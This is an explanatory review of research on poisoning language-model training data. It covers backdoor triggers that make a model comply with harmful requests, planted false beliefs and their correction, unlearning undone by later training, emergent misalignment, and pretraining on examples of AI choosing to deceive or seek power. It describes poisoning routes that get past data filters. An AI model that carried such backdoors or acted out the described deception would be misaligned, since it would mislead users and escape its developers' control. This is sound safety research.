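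The last-layer formula predicts the same thing for a topic that appears only in the planted text, because cutting the text's share to a tenth means ten times as many steps and therefore the same number of relevant examples. Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned documents in total when many were packed into the same training step, which fits this prediction. They suggest that the effect depends on the number of separate steps that contain poison.

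The result was the same for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, mixing the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference. A newsroom that buys or generates its supervised fine-tuning data therefore cannot rely on volume to offset a few hundred bad examples.

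They also tested how further training on clean text affects a backdoor, using Pythia, a family of models with many published intermediate checkpoints. They took the halfway checkpoint of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger until it did so almost every time. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, a little over 1% of the original run. The behaviour slowly weakened, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned text, but they tried only three mixtures and declined to draw a rule from them. In one comparison, the backdoor that had faded faster at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

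Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals, by contrast, became more common during clean training. The two experiments used different models, different amounts of text in each step and different kinds of behaviour, so neither should be treated as the general rule. A slow decline resembles the drift that Luo and colleagues measured. If the cause is the same, clean training would eventually weaken a planted behaviour, but a developer could not tell how much training was enough.

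Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this question inconclusive. They note that Zhang and colleagues trained their larger models on less text than the rule of thumb recommends, and that Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models but did not plant them during pretraining.

Planted documents also have to get into a corpus to have any effect. Zhang and colleagues expect their belief conversations to pass most filters because they are fluent English with nothing offensive in them, whereas a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that needs no access to Wikipedia. Anyone can post in the public discussion areas of web pages, and a crawler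 may collect the posts along with the page. They built an analysis called HalfLife to estimate how much of this text survives crawling and cleaning, and concluded that the route is feasible. A false arson count in the comments under an accurate news story could reach a corpus the same way, without an attacker.

### When the corpus also contains the truth

The result about document counts may not carry over to false claims. No clean document contains the trigger, so nothing in the corpus counteracts the poisoned examples. Accurate reports of a real event do counteract a false claim about it, and a larger corpus has more of those reports. By the last-layer formula, a model trained for long enough on a mixture gives each answer about as often as the mixture does. It would therefore give the planted response to a trigger nearly every time, but repeat the false account of the bushfire arson arrests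 only about as often as that account appears in passages about them.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied this share directly. They continued pretraining published Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France or the fastest animal, each paired with a plausible wrong answer (Marseille, the tiger). They wrote the passages in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, social media, forums and academic papers, and made 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of them false. Training took about 12,000 steps of four passages each, or roughly 900 passages per fact.

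When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% with 50% false passages and to over 55% with 90% or more, reaching about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The study's opening summary gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% upwards, but the detailed results do not support that. Usually, between a quarter and a third of answers matched neither option, and that proportion changed little.

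When unclear answers are excluded, the share of false answers is quite close to the share of poison in the data. In the model with 3 billion parameters, 10% poison gave 8% false answers and 64% correct ones, so about one definite answer in nine was false. Churina and colleagues describe this as false knowledge overwriting true knowledge. A simpler description, at the lower doses, is that the model learned to repeat true and false statements in about the proportions it read them.

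This matters to a newsroom that plans continued pretraining on its own archive, because the effect depends on the share of passages about the fires that are wrong, which has little to do with the archive's overall accuracy. An archive could be 99.9% correct and still have only three stories about arson arrests, all from the week in January 2020 when the wrong number was circulating. On that topic it would be 100% poison. Three stories would probably be too few to change the model, since Churina and colleagues first saw a visible shift after about 1,000 steps of pure poison, or nearly 80 passages per fact. But developers who add paraphrases to help a model absorb its archive would also multiply the wrong stories.

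Churina and colleagues found that a model's preference stayed the same for long stretches, then switched quickly to the false answer. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones or those tied to a particular time. If that holds more widely, a test on obscure facts would make a contaminated archive look safer than it is.

### How far the planted answers spread

Churina and colleagues also asked the same questions in Russian, using translations made and checked by a native speaker. Correct answers became less common in both languages. The models increasingly gave the planted answer in English, but in Russian they more often gave an unclear one. Someone who checked only the Russian answers would see that the model had become vague about a fact, but not which falsehood had caused it.

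When given their own false answers and asked to explain the reasoning, models from early in training invented plausible support. One explained that helium has the atomic number 4 because its nucleus has four protons, though it has two. Another described how 5 × 6 comes to 25. After more than 1,000 steps, the models still gave the false answers but no longer explained them coherently. The model that gave Marseille as France's capital started writing as if planning a weekend trip there, and another repeated "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. By then the training had clearly damaged the models in ways that a competent developer would notice and avoid, so the early checkpoints are probably the better guide to a real case.

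The effects on other tasks are harder to interpret. Scores fell sharply at every dose on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, but mostly held steady on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and on a measure of harmless and helpful behaviour. On formal logic, the 7-billion-parameter model improved a great deal with only 10% false passages, while the 3-billion-parameter model did not. Churina and colleagues also continued pretraining control models without any poison. The controls' HellaSwag scores fell much less, and their logic scores did not improve. It is unclear why false passages, such as one claiming that tigers outrun cheetahs, would improve logic. Until somebody repeats the result, it is safer to conclude only that TruthfulQA would not have revealed the damage.

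They also looked for the false answers inside the models with the logit lens, a method that applies a model's final output step to its internal state at an earlier layer, to see which answer would be ahead if processing stopped there. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the cheetah stayed ahead on the question about the fastest animal until about layer 26 of 36, and then the balance swung heavily to the tiger. The cheetah was an unusually clear case, since the middle layers favoured neither answer by much when averaged over all 52 questions. But the swing towards the false answer in the last ten layers was general whenever at least half the passages were false.

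Another test ran a poisoned model on a question and replaced its internal state at one layer with the clean model's. This restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best near the final layers. The result is less informative than it sounds, because a state taken from near the end of the clean model already contains most of its answer. The swap also worked less well when the poisoned model preferred the false answer more strongly.

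If the logit-lens reading is right, continued pretraining on falsehoods acts much like fine-tuning in the suppression experiments, changing the final output and leaving much of the earlier processing alone. The truth these models learned in their original pretraining might then be fairly easy to recover, but a model that had been trained on only the false claim would have no truth to recover. Churina and colleagues did not try retraining their models on the truth. When they presented an earlier version of *Layer of Truth* in 2025, they listed ways of reversing the changes as work in progress.

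### Distance from a real release

All the models in these experiments are small or only partly trained. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size. Their 604-million-parameter model averaged 47%, only four points less than the model nearly twelve times its size, which suggests that the larger models needed more text. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion.

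This could push the results in either direction. A half-trained model has been trained on less text about mountains, so it may more easily learn the falsehood that Mont Blanc is the tallest. But Zhang and colleagues could not plant compliance with harmful requests because their models were too weak to learn it, and a stronger model might have learned it from the same text. Churina and colleagues started from fully pretrained models, but they planted their falsehoods after pretraining and did no post-training, so their work does not test whether the falsehoods would persist through it.

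The post-training was also modest, as Zhang and colleagues used only two public datasets. A company preparing a release uses far more varied material, some of which will happen to cover geography, printers or Australian news. That material may accidentally correct a planted claim, or reinforce it if the replies come from another model that repeats the claim.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers of large models study the question at full scale by planting harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data, at several doses, and checking which ones remain at the end of the pipeline. This would work well for triggers but would be harder for misinformation. A developer could safely plant an invented fact, such as the name of the mayor of a nonexistent town, but no other text would contradict it, so the model would probably learn it the way it learns a trigger. To imitate the bushfire claim,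 the developer would have to plant a falsehood about something real in a model it intended to release.

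## Experiments that fine-tune a model to correct a known falsehood

A developer that knows which claim is false can write training text that contradicts it. Getting the model to give the true answer is then fairly easy, but getting it to use that answer in other tasks is harder. Few researchers have checked whether a correction survives later training.

### False capitals and matched controls

Tian and Rizoiu ran the most detailed tests, which used false capitals. For their two smallest models, they wrote 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries, then added up to 1,000 more statements about each of 11 target countries. They trained one copy of the model on added statements that named the true capital and another on added statements that named a false one ("The capital of France is Berlin"), with the same sentence patterns at the same points in the run. A third copy was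 trained on the same true statements as the first but with a different random seed, which showed how much two models trained on true statements differ by chance.

The truthful copies matter because further training itself harms the model. After training on a false capital, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. The copy trained on the true capital lost nearly as much, so the falsehood accounted for only 0.31 points. MMLU also failed to detect what the model had learned. After training on the false claim that the spleen is on the right side of the body, the same model preferred the false location on all 12 probes but still answered both MMLU questions about the spleen's location correctly.

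The capital game tested the model's decisions. Each of its eight city cards has a pattern of seven ones and zeros, and any two patterns differ in four places. For each of the seven places, a question names the four cards with a 1 there and asks whether the country's capital is among them. To cancel any general habit of saying "true", the scoring compares each answer with the model's answer for the other four cards. A fixed rule then picks the card whose pattern best matches the seven answers. Because the true and false capitals differ on four questions, the false card can beat the true card only if at least three of those four answers match its pattern, or if two match and the tie-break selects it.

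The table shows the results after 1,000 added statements per country, in percent, averaged over five runs. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the truthfully trained copy and the second for the copy trained on false capitals.

| Model | Prefers false capital when probed directly | Picks false capital in the game | Picks true capital in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
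| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

A short calculation shows where the gap between the probes and the game comes from. In the smallest model, a single separating question favoured the false capital's side on 42.4% of boards. If the four answers were independent, at least three of them would favour it with probability

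4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21

which is close to the 21.3% in the table. The truthfully trained copies favoured the false side 27% to 29% of the time, which gives 6% to 7%, and the observed rate was 6.9%. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation ignores ties and the other six cards. But it suggests that the rule itself hides little. The model always preferred the false city as the ending of a sentence about the capital, and still leaned towards the true one on most yes-or-no questions. Its training text consisted of such sentences, which may be why the falsehood was strongest there.

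False training also caused errors that look unrelated to it. Gemma picked the true capital 26.4 points less often, but picked the false one only 10.3 points more often. When some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the answers taken together can best match a third city. A newsroom that saw its assistant make such a mistake would have no obvious reason to suspect a false belief about the capital.

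The wording of a task can also bring out the falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu asked models for the currency used in a country's capital. One model trained on false capitals correctly answered "Chilean peso" when asked for only the currency, but wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro" when it had to name the capital first. Across 231 such questions to the three models of this size, the answer matched the false city 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it did not. A correction that works on short answers may therefore fail when the assistant writes out its steps.

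### A correct answer can hide a large change

Some facts passed the direct probes even after false training. With 500 false statements about each target country against the 465 true ones, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs). Tian and Rizoiu measured how narrow these passes were. They took the model's average log probability per token for the false capital, subtracted the same figure for the true capital, and called the difference the margin. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The preference for the false answer is then

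preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

and a fact fails the probe when this exceeds 0.5.

In the truthfully trained copy, the 15 passing facts had an average margin of −18.4 nats per token, which gives a preference for the false capital of 1 / (1 + e^18.4), or about 0.00000001. After false training, their margin was −0.15, a preference of 0.46. The probe records a pass in both cases. The 18 facts that failed finished at a margin of +0.30, a preference of 0.57. The two groups ended up almost level, but a tester who recorded only pass or fail would have counted 15 facts as sound and 18 as corrupted.

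The near-failures affected decisions. The smallest model switched from the true card to the false one on 63 boards, and those 15 facts accounted for 26 of them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they accounted for 12 of 18. Between two truthfully trained copies, there were about 3 comparable switches for the smallest model and about 1.5 for the larger one.

The preference also followed the share of false statements quite closely. In the smallest model it averaged 0.17 when 100 of 565 statements about a country were false (18%) and 0.61 when 1,000 of 1,465 were (68%). This resembles Churina and colleagues' finding that models repeat true and false statements in roughly the proportions they were trained on. A probe that records only which answer scores higher hides this gradual shift. By that measure, 54.5% of facts were corrupted after 500 false statements per country and all of them after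 1,000.

A model can also pass a test that compares probabilities and still write the falsehood. In a smaller study of three models, Tian and Rizoiu found 16 written answers that gave the false capital although the true one scored higher, and none that gave the true capital when the false one scored higher. Tests of a corrected model should therefore check its written answers as well as its scores.

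### Clean text, true statements and the cost of correction

Continued training on clean text did not remove the false capitals, as the last-layer formula predicts. In two single runs, Tian and Rizoiu trained the models on four times as much clean text as false text, and the models still gave the false capital in about half of 24 direct answers.

True statements worked much better than fresh clean text. One Llama 3.1 model and one Gemma 2 model that had learned 12 false capitals were trained on 128,000 tokens that included the true statements, then on 512,000 tokens that did not mention the countries. At the end, neither model gave a false capital in any of its 48 factual probes. When fresh clean text replaced the true statements, the Llama model still asserted 11 of the 12 false capitals and the Gemma model all 12. The second stage of training tested whether the corrected falsehoods would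 return, and they did not, though the test was run only once per model.

In the study that had replaced the true statements with false ones, the corrected models played the game below chance. After the false training but before correction, these models had picked the true card 81% to 94% of the time, presumably because they still drew on what they had learned in pretraining. After correction, the model got all five direct probes right but the game wrong on 696 of 825 boards.

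The corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of the 825 boards, so the old falsehood was not resurfacing. Instead, they had stopped giving useful yes-or-no answers, answering "true" on 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of those where it was not. Clean models given the same true statements kept playing well, so Tian and Rizoiu attribute the collapse to the earlier false training. To rule out an effect of further training in general, they compared correction with training on the same amount of clean text, in both false-trained and clean models. Correction lowered the false-trained models' scores by 67, 27 and 72 points more than the clean models' scores in the three runs.

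This finding may not generalise far. The researchers began with nine combinations of model and type of fact, but dropped six before any false training because the clean models could not play the game well enough. In two of the remaining three, some clean models fell below the same standard after further training. The finding therefore comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one type of fact. A companion experiment on Gemma added practice on unrelated puzzles to the true statements, to try to preserve the model's skills. With this practice, Gemma got both the fact and the decision right in 3 of 24 cases, against 7 of 24 with the true statements alone. The skills also deteriorated in models that had never seen a falsehood, so long runs of short, repetitive statements may simply be a bad way to train a model.

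Web text that contains a false claim usually contains the truth as well, so an inherited falsehood probably resembles the case in their other study, where false statements appeared alongside true ones. Most of the decisions in that study survived correction, but a trace of the falsehood remained, as the last-layer formula predicts. The margin in favour of the true capital was 4.5 to 5.1 nats in the corrected models and 12.9 to 16.8 in clean models that had received the same true statements. By the preference formula, the false capital still had a weight of about 1% in the corrected models, compared with less than 0.0003% in the clean ones. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards and the clean ones on 72.

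### Rewriting the bushfire posts

The bushfire experiment tested a different remedy, correcting the text before the model trains on it. Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the false Facebook posts to match the police figures and trained fresh copies of the model on the corrected posts. (The appendix identifies this model as Qwen2.5 1.5B, but the main text names Qwen3.5.) These copies presented arson arrests as fact in 3 of 36 answers, compared with 15 for copies trained on the false posts and one for copies trained on neutral text.

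The rewritten posts mostly removed the false story but did not teach the facts well. Models trained on them gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as models trained on the false posts (17). They typically said police had charged 14 people over deliberately lit fires, when the correct number was 24. Models trained on neutral text made only two such errors because they seldom mentioned charges. Even after training on passages written for clarity, models gave a fully accurate account in only 1 of 12 answers to the main questions and 2 of 36 answers to the others.

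Models trained on the false posts kept overstating how many people police had charged, even after they had mostly stopped giving the false figure of 183. They gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies partway through training and in 3 of 48 by the end, with most of the others changing to 133. Tian and Rizoiu then applied two decision rules to each reply, whether the count was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true count of 24 is below both thresholds, but 133 is above both. Wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 over the same period. The neutral models also got 68 of 96 wrong at the end, often by guessing 133 without having seen the posts, so the misinformation accounts for only part of the error rate. Models trained on the rewritten posts got 48 of 96 wrong.

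These results are somewhat relevant to debunking articles, which usually repeat a claim to deny it. Tian and Rizoiu left out the one rebuttal post among their sources, so they did not test that format. But when they tested the number and the wording separately, they found that a model can learn either without the other. Models trained on passages with the wrong number but accurate legal wording gave 183 in 41.7% of answers and did not mention arrests. A newsroom that repeats "183" and "arson arrests" in its corrections may reinforce both phrases even when it denies the claim, so stating only what happened would be safer.

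Putting the facts in the prompt also helped. When the prompt explained the difference between charges and wider legal action, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong count. The weights had not changed, so the claim could return whenever the prompt left out the explanation.

### How deep a new belief goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how thoroughly training can replace one answer with another. They planted falsehoods, which is much the same as correcting them, since both teach a model something it did not previously favour. For each of 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and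 textbook chapters. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture using a low-rank adapter. Without precautions such as the web pages, the model kept raising the planted claim in unrelated conversations.

To test whether the model believed the claim, they checked whether it used the claim in tasks that didn't ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

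Most of the planted claims survived all this. The models often defended them and cited details from the invented world. Asking a reasoning model to think for longer made almost no difference. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity falls off with the cube of distance, were fragile. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it.

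Two methods that need less computing did worse. With a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), the model applied the false claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit, which edits chosen weights directly, changed isolated statements but did not produce a consistent belief. If a newsroom only adds the police figures to its system prompt, the assistant will therefore probably give way to a reader who argues.

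For the bushfire claim these results are fairly encouraging. The truth about the arrests is unremarkable, and Slocum and colleagues found that the more probable a model considered a claim beforehand, the more easily training planted it. Their recipe also suggests how to write corrections:

- Models began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Generating the full 40,000 cost about $80 per claim with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one.
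- With the total fixed at 40,000, a narrow range of documents taught the model to answer direct questions just as well as a wide one. Only the wide range got it to use the claim in other tasks.
- Invented conversations worked as well as documents if the model learned to predict the user's words as well as the assistant's. Training only on the replies, as SFT normally does, worked less well.
- Attributing the documents to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference.

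Limited variety may help to explain the capital game. Tian and Rizoiu used five sentence templates for both the false statements and the corrections, and their models could finish such sentences correctly but do little else with the fact. Nobody has repeated their correction with thousands of varied documents. The point about sources means a newsroom cannot count on its reputation to give its archive extra weight. If the archive reported 183 arrests in one week and 24 charges in the next, the model's answer will probably depend on how often and how plainly each version appears.

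Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations with ordinary linear probes for truth, which classified most planted claims as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between planted falsehoods and genuine knowledge, still detected most of the planted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't show that the models disbelieved the claims it detected, because the probe may have responded to quirks of the invented documents, such as their using more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

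### Training a model against what it holds true

Corrective fine-tuning may have side effects on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-workers reported that fine-tuning on harmful data in one narrow field can make a model misbehave in others, which they called emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that harmless but false data can do the same. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, at five levels of wrongness. A trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the mildest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the worst. They then asked the models unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. Misaligned answers made up 4% of the total after training on the mildest arithmetic errors and more than 60% after the worst.

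The researchers think the cause is a conflict inside the model. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers but still preferred the right ones in multiple-choice tests. To test this in a more realistic setting, the researchers chose 12 recent or well-known facts that the model clearly held to be true, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and trained a separate model to assert the opposite of each. They used a linear probe to measure how strongly each model still represented the true version. The more strongly it did, the more misaligned its answers were, with correlations across the facts of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

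Misalignment depended partly on how the training text was generated. One version of the data came from a model instructed to answer incorrectly and never admit it, and the other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the false claim was true. Both versions asserted the same falsehood, but the second caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Screening would not have revealed which version was worse, because a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets. The same kind of filter caught at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

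Another possible explanation is that answers from a model trying to be wrong carry traces of that intent in their wording, and the fine-tuned model learns the intent along with the claim. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a simple word-counting classifier could tell the two versions apart, though they attributed this to surface wording.

Their argument implies a risk in correcting falsehoods, because a true update looks like a lie to a model that disbelieves it. If the newsroom's model is sure that police arrested 183 arsonists, training it to say otherwise could set up the same conflict. Their experiments do not test this. The true statements they used agreed with what the model already held, and caused no rise in misalignment. They also excluded facts on which the model had no firm view, and a minor Australian news story may well be one of those. They tested only adapters trained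 on question-and-answer pairs, not the kind of document training that Slocum and colleagues used. Still, both sets of results favour corrections that explain what happened over corrections that only drill the new answer, and running a general safety test before and after takes little effort.

### When later training brings the old answer back

Developers usually keep updating a model after correcting it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how harmless updates can undo unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget chosen material. One common unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted answers less probable.

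Researchers used a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. A Llama 2 model had learned all of them, and the researchers made it forget ten authors with gradient ascent and two other methods. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets and asked for the forgotten authors' full names. One set contained other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The other used the same wording to ask for the full names of different authors. The second set brought back far more of the forgotten names with all three methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the other facts restored none of the names, while a few steps on the similar questions restored them.

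Every target answer began with nearly the same phrase, "The full name of the author is". Unlearning mostly made that phrase improbable and affected the names less, so when later training made the phrase probable again, the names came back. Yoon and colleagues therefore reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning. No name came back after 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded set, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

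They also rechecked an earlier claim that text on the same topic revives forgotten material. When they trained on each set for the same number of steps, meaningless filler revived removed Harry Potter trivia about as well as text about Harry Potter did. So a newsroom cannot protect a correction by keeping bushfire stories out of later updates. Questions about arrests at a protest, phrased like the old ones about arson, might be more likely than those stories to undo it.

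Unlearning, unlike correction, suppresses an answer without supplying a better one. Training a model to refuse the question has the same weakness, and Yoon and colleagues found that safety methods such as DPO, used this way, were much more vulnerable to relearning than unlearning was. A true replacement answer may hold better, as the corrected capitals did through 512,000 tokens of later training. But that training used general background text that did not imitate the form of the corrections, so it was an easier test than the one in which unlearning of the invented authors failed. Low-rank adapters, the way to update a model that needs the least computing power, restored the forgotten names faster than full fine-tuning did, so the newsroom should repeat its bushfire tests after every adapter it adds.

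## Experiments that pretrain from scratch on chosen data

A developer who pretrains a model can leave a false claim out of the data instead of correcting it later. To measure the benefit, researchers pretrain several models on data that differ in only one respect, give them the same post-training, and compare the finished assistants. Zhang and colleagues did this by planting beliefs in some models' pretraining data, and the models trained on clean data favoured the false answers less often than the poisoned ones.

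Other experiments with this design look at how an assistant behaves, how offensive its language is, or how much dangerous knowledge it has. Their results apply to false claims only by analogy, which is much closer in some cases than in others.

### Good and bad examples of AI behaviour

The web contains plenty of science fiction about murderous computers and plenty of articles about how AI might deceive people. Developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI, so it might behave the way those texts describe. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Only the material about AI differed:

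- The unfiltered model trained on the data as it was.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that matched a long list of terms about AI, roughly 9% of the data, and filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
- The third model trained on the unfiltered data plus bad examples, which are invented documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and does something harmful. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
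- The fourth trained on the unfiltered data plus the same proportion of good examples, in which an AI faces the same kind of choice and acts well.

Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents as news articles, textbook chapters, film summaries and so on. Each document took its scenario from one of 2,671 test questions, which a language model had drafted from articles about AI safety. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Each question was the basis for about 2,800 good examples and as many bad ones. Another 1,503 questions, drafted from textbooks, had no matching documents and tested whether the effect extended to such questions.

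The table gives the percentage of article-based questions on which each model chose the harmful action. The finished assistants had a system prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless. The rows for later stages come from additional models that got the invented documents only near the end of training.

| Material about AI in the training data | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
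| Unfiltered web text | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Filtered web text | 30.9 | 27.7 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| Good examples in a short final stage only | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Bad examples in a short final stage only | 73.5 | 42.6 |

Removing most discussion of AI lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 31%, and adding good examples lowered it to 9%. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% for the filtered one and 6% for the one with good examples. Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate only to 34%, while the model with good examples stayed at 9%.

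Adding good text therefore worked much better than removing bad text, and doing both helped only slightly more (7% after post-training). The filtered model also scored close to chance on personality tests, which the researchers attributed to a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave. Tian and Rizoiu's neutral models had a similar gap, since they seldom mentioned the charges. If the newsroom pretrained a model on a corpus without the false posts, the corpus would still need passages that report the 24 charges plainly.

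One reason to be careful with the comparison between pretraining and post-training is that the good examples closely resembled the test. Fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, did much worse than these targeted documents. The researchers suggest that most of the words in stories go to plot and scenery, and that the targeted documents' similarity to the test questions may explain much of the difference.

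Second, the questions were about deception and seeking power, but the safety examples in post-training mostly taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid toxic language. So fine-tuning can do better than the 34%. The researchers also ran their questions on published models trained without the invented documents. With the same system prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the harmful action 8% of the time and Olmo 3 7B 13% of the time. Those models differ in many other ways, including how much text they trained on, but they show that a developer can reach a rate of about 9% without such documents.

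### Late additions worked nearly as well

The researchers also tested whether the good examples had to be there from the start. In one variant, they added them only during midtraining, about the last 10% of the run. In another, they continued pretraining the finished unfiltered base model on one billion more tokens, half of them good examples and half repeats of the midtraining data. They then gave each model the usual SFT and DPO.

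The second variant matched the model that had good examples throughout, at 9% with the system prompt, and came close without it (15% against 13%). It used about a tenth as many invented tokens. Because the second variant doesn't require pretraining from scratch, a newsroom could do the same to any published base model at a small fraction of the cost. It would then have to run post-training itself, since the good examples came before that stage and nobody has tested whether they work as well on a finished assistant.

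Models trained with good examples scored slightly lower on general ability, averaging two to four percentage points below the unfiltered model across seven benchmarks. Some individual scores fell further, such as a test of physical common sense that dropped from 66% to 55% when the examples were included throughout training. Each run took about 20,000 GPU hours, so the researchers trained only one copy of each model and cannot say how much of the difference is due to chance.

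To see whether the good behaviour would wear off, they fine-tuned the finished assistants on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rate of harmful choices stayed about the same for every model, including the unfiltered one, so the result does not favour chosen pretraining data over post-training. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity predicts a drift back towards pretraining behaviour, which did not appear here. This suggests that harmless fine-tuning is less of a threat to either approach than the theory implies.

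However, when the researchers fine-tuned the models by training adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports, all four showed emergent misalignment. No choice of pretraining data consistently protected them.

### Does a model need some bad text?

The model that trained on bad examples throughout had the highest rate of harmful choices of the four original base models, at 51%. After post-training, however, its rate was 21%, lower than the unfiltered model's 34% and the filtered model's 28%. The researchers suggest that bad text early in training may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

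That idea comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, who studied toxic language. A model has to store far more features than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that represent different features overlap. Li and colleagues measure a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

where v(i) is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one. If N features share M dimensions, the largest entanglement among them cannot be lower than

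√((N − M) / ((N − 1) M))

In Li and colleagues' smallest experiment, a model with four internal dimensions learned 12 features, so the lower limit on entanglement was about 0.43. The measured average was near 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than average, and their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples of them. They conclude that a model trained on carefully cleaned text may store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for something else, so that pushing against toxicity will damage that other feature too.

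They then trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web text, plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and raised the share of 4chan text in steps from zero to 25%. As that share rose, the base models wrote more toxic text but got better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones. Linear probes on the models' internal activations also became more accurate.

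Li and colleagues mostly used steering to remove the toxicity. They found the 30 places in the model where a probe best separated toxic from harmless text, and shifted the activations there away from toxicity as the model wrote. After steering, models trained on some 4chan data produced less toxic text than the one trained only on C4, but with too much 4chan data, toxicity rose again. Li and colleagues report that steering balanced low toxicity and general ability better than SFT and DPO did. Their claim to have settled whether developers should filter toxic data is too strong, because they tested only small models and one kind of bad text.

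In *Alignment Pretraining*, post-training lowered the rate of harmful choices by 11 points in the unfiltered model. It lowered the rate by 30 points in the model that saw bad examples throughout, 25 points in the one that saw them only in midtraining, and 31 points in the one that saw them only at the end. Post-training therefore removed more from the models with bad examples, as Li and colleagues would expect, though part of the larger drop may come from there being more to remove. But when the bad examples came late, the rate started so high that it still ended at 42% or 43%, well above the unfiltered model's.

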